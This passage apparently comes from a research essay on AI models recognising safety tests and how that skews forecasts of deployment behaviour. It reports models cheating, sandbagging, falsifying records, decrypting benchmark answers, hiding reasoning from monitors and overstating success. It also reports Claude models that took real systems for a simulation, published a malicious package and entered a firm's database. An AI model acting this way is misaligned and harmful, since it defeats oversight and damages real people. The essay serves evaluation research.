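3. Recognising a test changes how often the model misbehaves.

If all three are true, the suites share a distortion that real use lacks. Results on each suite can then accurately predict results on the others, while all of them mispredict behavior in deployment.

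Let $r_k$ be the failure rate that the model would have on suite $k$ if it took the prompts for real use, and suppose that recognition lowers every rate by $\delta$. The forecast error for suite $k$ is

$$(r_k - \delta) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k}(r_j - \delta) = r_k - \bar r_{-k}.$$

The $\delta$ cancels, so the held-out errors are the same whether $\delta$ is zero or ten percentage points. Adding more suites doesn't help. None of the measured groups included real use, so no finite $\Gamma$ in the earlier guarantees covers it.

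The analyst decides whether every group is a test suite, but only experiments can show whether a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour as a result. A model may identify a test when asked, yet never consider whether it is being tested while working. It may also notice a test without writing that down, or write "this looks like a test" and continue as before.

### What GPT-5.2 recognised

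Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test or real use. A monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for reasoning about oversight, such as guesses about who might be grading the answer.

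| Measurement | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The separate copy calls it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning says it is an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning discusses oversight | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The copy recognised private tests as easily as public ones, so memorising published questions can't be the whole explanation. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Reasoning about oversight was most common in alignment tests, at 62% to 76%.

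The rate at which GPT-5.2 noticed an alignment test while working probably lies between the figures in the first two rows. The higher figure comes from a copy of the model that was asked directly whether it was a test and could read the whole conversation. The lower figure counts only recognition that the model put into words.

When GPT-5.2 replayed its own past conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. When GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, it wrote that it was in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, close to the 2.2 later seen in real use. These rates were close even though a new model has to continue conversations that contain another model's replies, which might look odd to it.

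A hypothetical example shows how such differences could distort a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations that it takes for real use and never in those it takes for tests, and that it recognises tests as often as GPT-5.2's separate copy did. Its misbehaviour rate would be at most 11 per 100,000 conversations in any of the test suites and 946 per 100,000 in real use. Holding out one suite at a time would give errors of at most 11 per 100,000, but the rate in real use would be at least 86 times higher than every forecast. Replayed conversations would give a rate of at least 860 per 100,000.

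### Newer models

Test recognition has become more common since those measurements. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

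Models' comments about being tested are also becoming a less reliable sign of whether they recognise a test. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The newer model may recognise fewer tests or mention fewer of those it recognises.

The institute's results make the second explanation plausible. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results from 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to, although the institute has no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

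### When recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To show that recognition has an effect, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes such experiments, in which removing a model's awareness of the test made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding awareness made it less common. When awareness has this effect, tests make a model look safer than it is.

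Other evidence points the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long agent tasks, both in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and naming a false objective lowered them. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrong.

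This may help explain a result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The experiment used a honeypot, a task built to elicit cheating, and added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line reveals that the model's behaviour is under test, which is close to naming the objective.

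Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a whole benchmark of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression is that outside honeypots it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. If each honeypot were held out in turn, the others would probably predict Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on it well. This evidence is only suggestive, because the work took a couple of days and included one ordinary task.

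Reasoning about oversight is not consistently linked to good behaviour either. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) at OpenAI studied this reasoning in o3 by comparing a version from before any safety training with the released model.

| Test | Reasoning about oversight | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
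| Deliberately answering questions badly | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

In both tests, the version that reasoned more about oversight misbehaved more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the released model stopped thinking about oversight in the first test or only stopped writing about it.

Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's score on an ability test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model recognised a web-search benchmark in some runs and decrypted the benchmark's answers.

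Developers publish more about how often models are aware of tests than about how that awareness affects their behavior. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for awareness using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that this figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The 43% could include cases where the model became more careful and cases where it played along because nothing seemed real. Tests would be trustworthy if models had what cheema calls evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same whether or not they believe they are being tested.

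### Mistaking the real internet for a test

The opposite mistake, treating real systems as part of a test, has already caused harm outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

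In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all apparently security firms' scanners. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database.

During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions, clearly described it as real in only 1%, and did not address whether it was real in the rest. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

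Anthropic then reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

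In a hacking exercise, attacking is the assigned task, so a model that believes it is in a test has less reason to hold back. This reverses the pattern Hobbhahn describes, so the sign of $\delta$ can depend on the kind of test. But mistaken beliefs explain only some of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company and attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

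In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a hacking task that could not be solved within its permitted scope, so holding out any one of them would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic has since built such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results do not show what they would do on a real network.

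This kind of harm can occur without a configuration error. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. In a few runs, the agents went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people.

### Real traffic as one of the groups

Including real traffic among the groups removes the first premise. This works for common behaviour in ordinary chat, where replayed conversations look almost as natural to the model as real ones.

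The analyst should report the error for real traffic separately. Suppose eleven test suites all show a failure rate of 2% and real traffic shows 12%. Holding out the real traffic gives an error of ten percentage points, but holding out any one suite gives an error of 0.9. The average over all twelve rounds is 1.7 points, which hides most of the gap. A company also needs several groups of real traffic, such as different customers or months, because it can't measure how much the gap varies from a single group.

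Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Replaying one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated failure rate for this selection. This can work only if past conversations contain the situation that triggers the failure.

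High-stakes situations, such as one in which a model could publish malicious software unsupervised, rarely appear in logs. To study one, a tester usually has to invent it, and the model may then recognise it as a test.

When an agent uses tools heavily, the simulated tool results can reveal to it that its task is a replay. If a task had 200 results and each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such clue would be 87%. OpenAI's realistic simulated endings suggest that a careful simulation can do much better than this. But the simulator uses the original conversation as a guide, and that helps less when the new model takes a different path, as it might when it misbehaves in a new way.

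Logs of real agent work involve no simulation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of them, and of overstating success in another 2% or so. Such logs can reveal common faults in models already in use, but a fault that occurs in one session in 10,000 would have a 42% chance of not appearing in 8,600 sessions.

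Tests on real traffic can also miss bad behavior, since OpenAI's replays leave out the more private kinds of conversation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI warn that a model might behave well only where it expects someone to be watching, and might conclude that a setting with sensitive data keeps fewer logs. Such a model would look safe in every group that the company can replay. The two researchers found no sign of this in practice. Reasoning about oversight occurred in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment setting.

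A company can also measure the gap between test and real behaviour by comparing each model's test results with what it does in similar real situations, as Hsu and Arnesen have begun to do. If models were exchangeable, measuring six of them would give at least a 6/7 (86%) chance that the seventh model's gap is no larger than the largest of the first six. But models' awareness of being tested has been rising from one release to the next, and its effect can change abruptly in a single release. For example, the line about a behaviour benchmark lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate by four percentage points and Fable 5.2's by 27.
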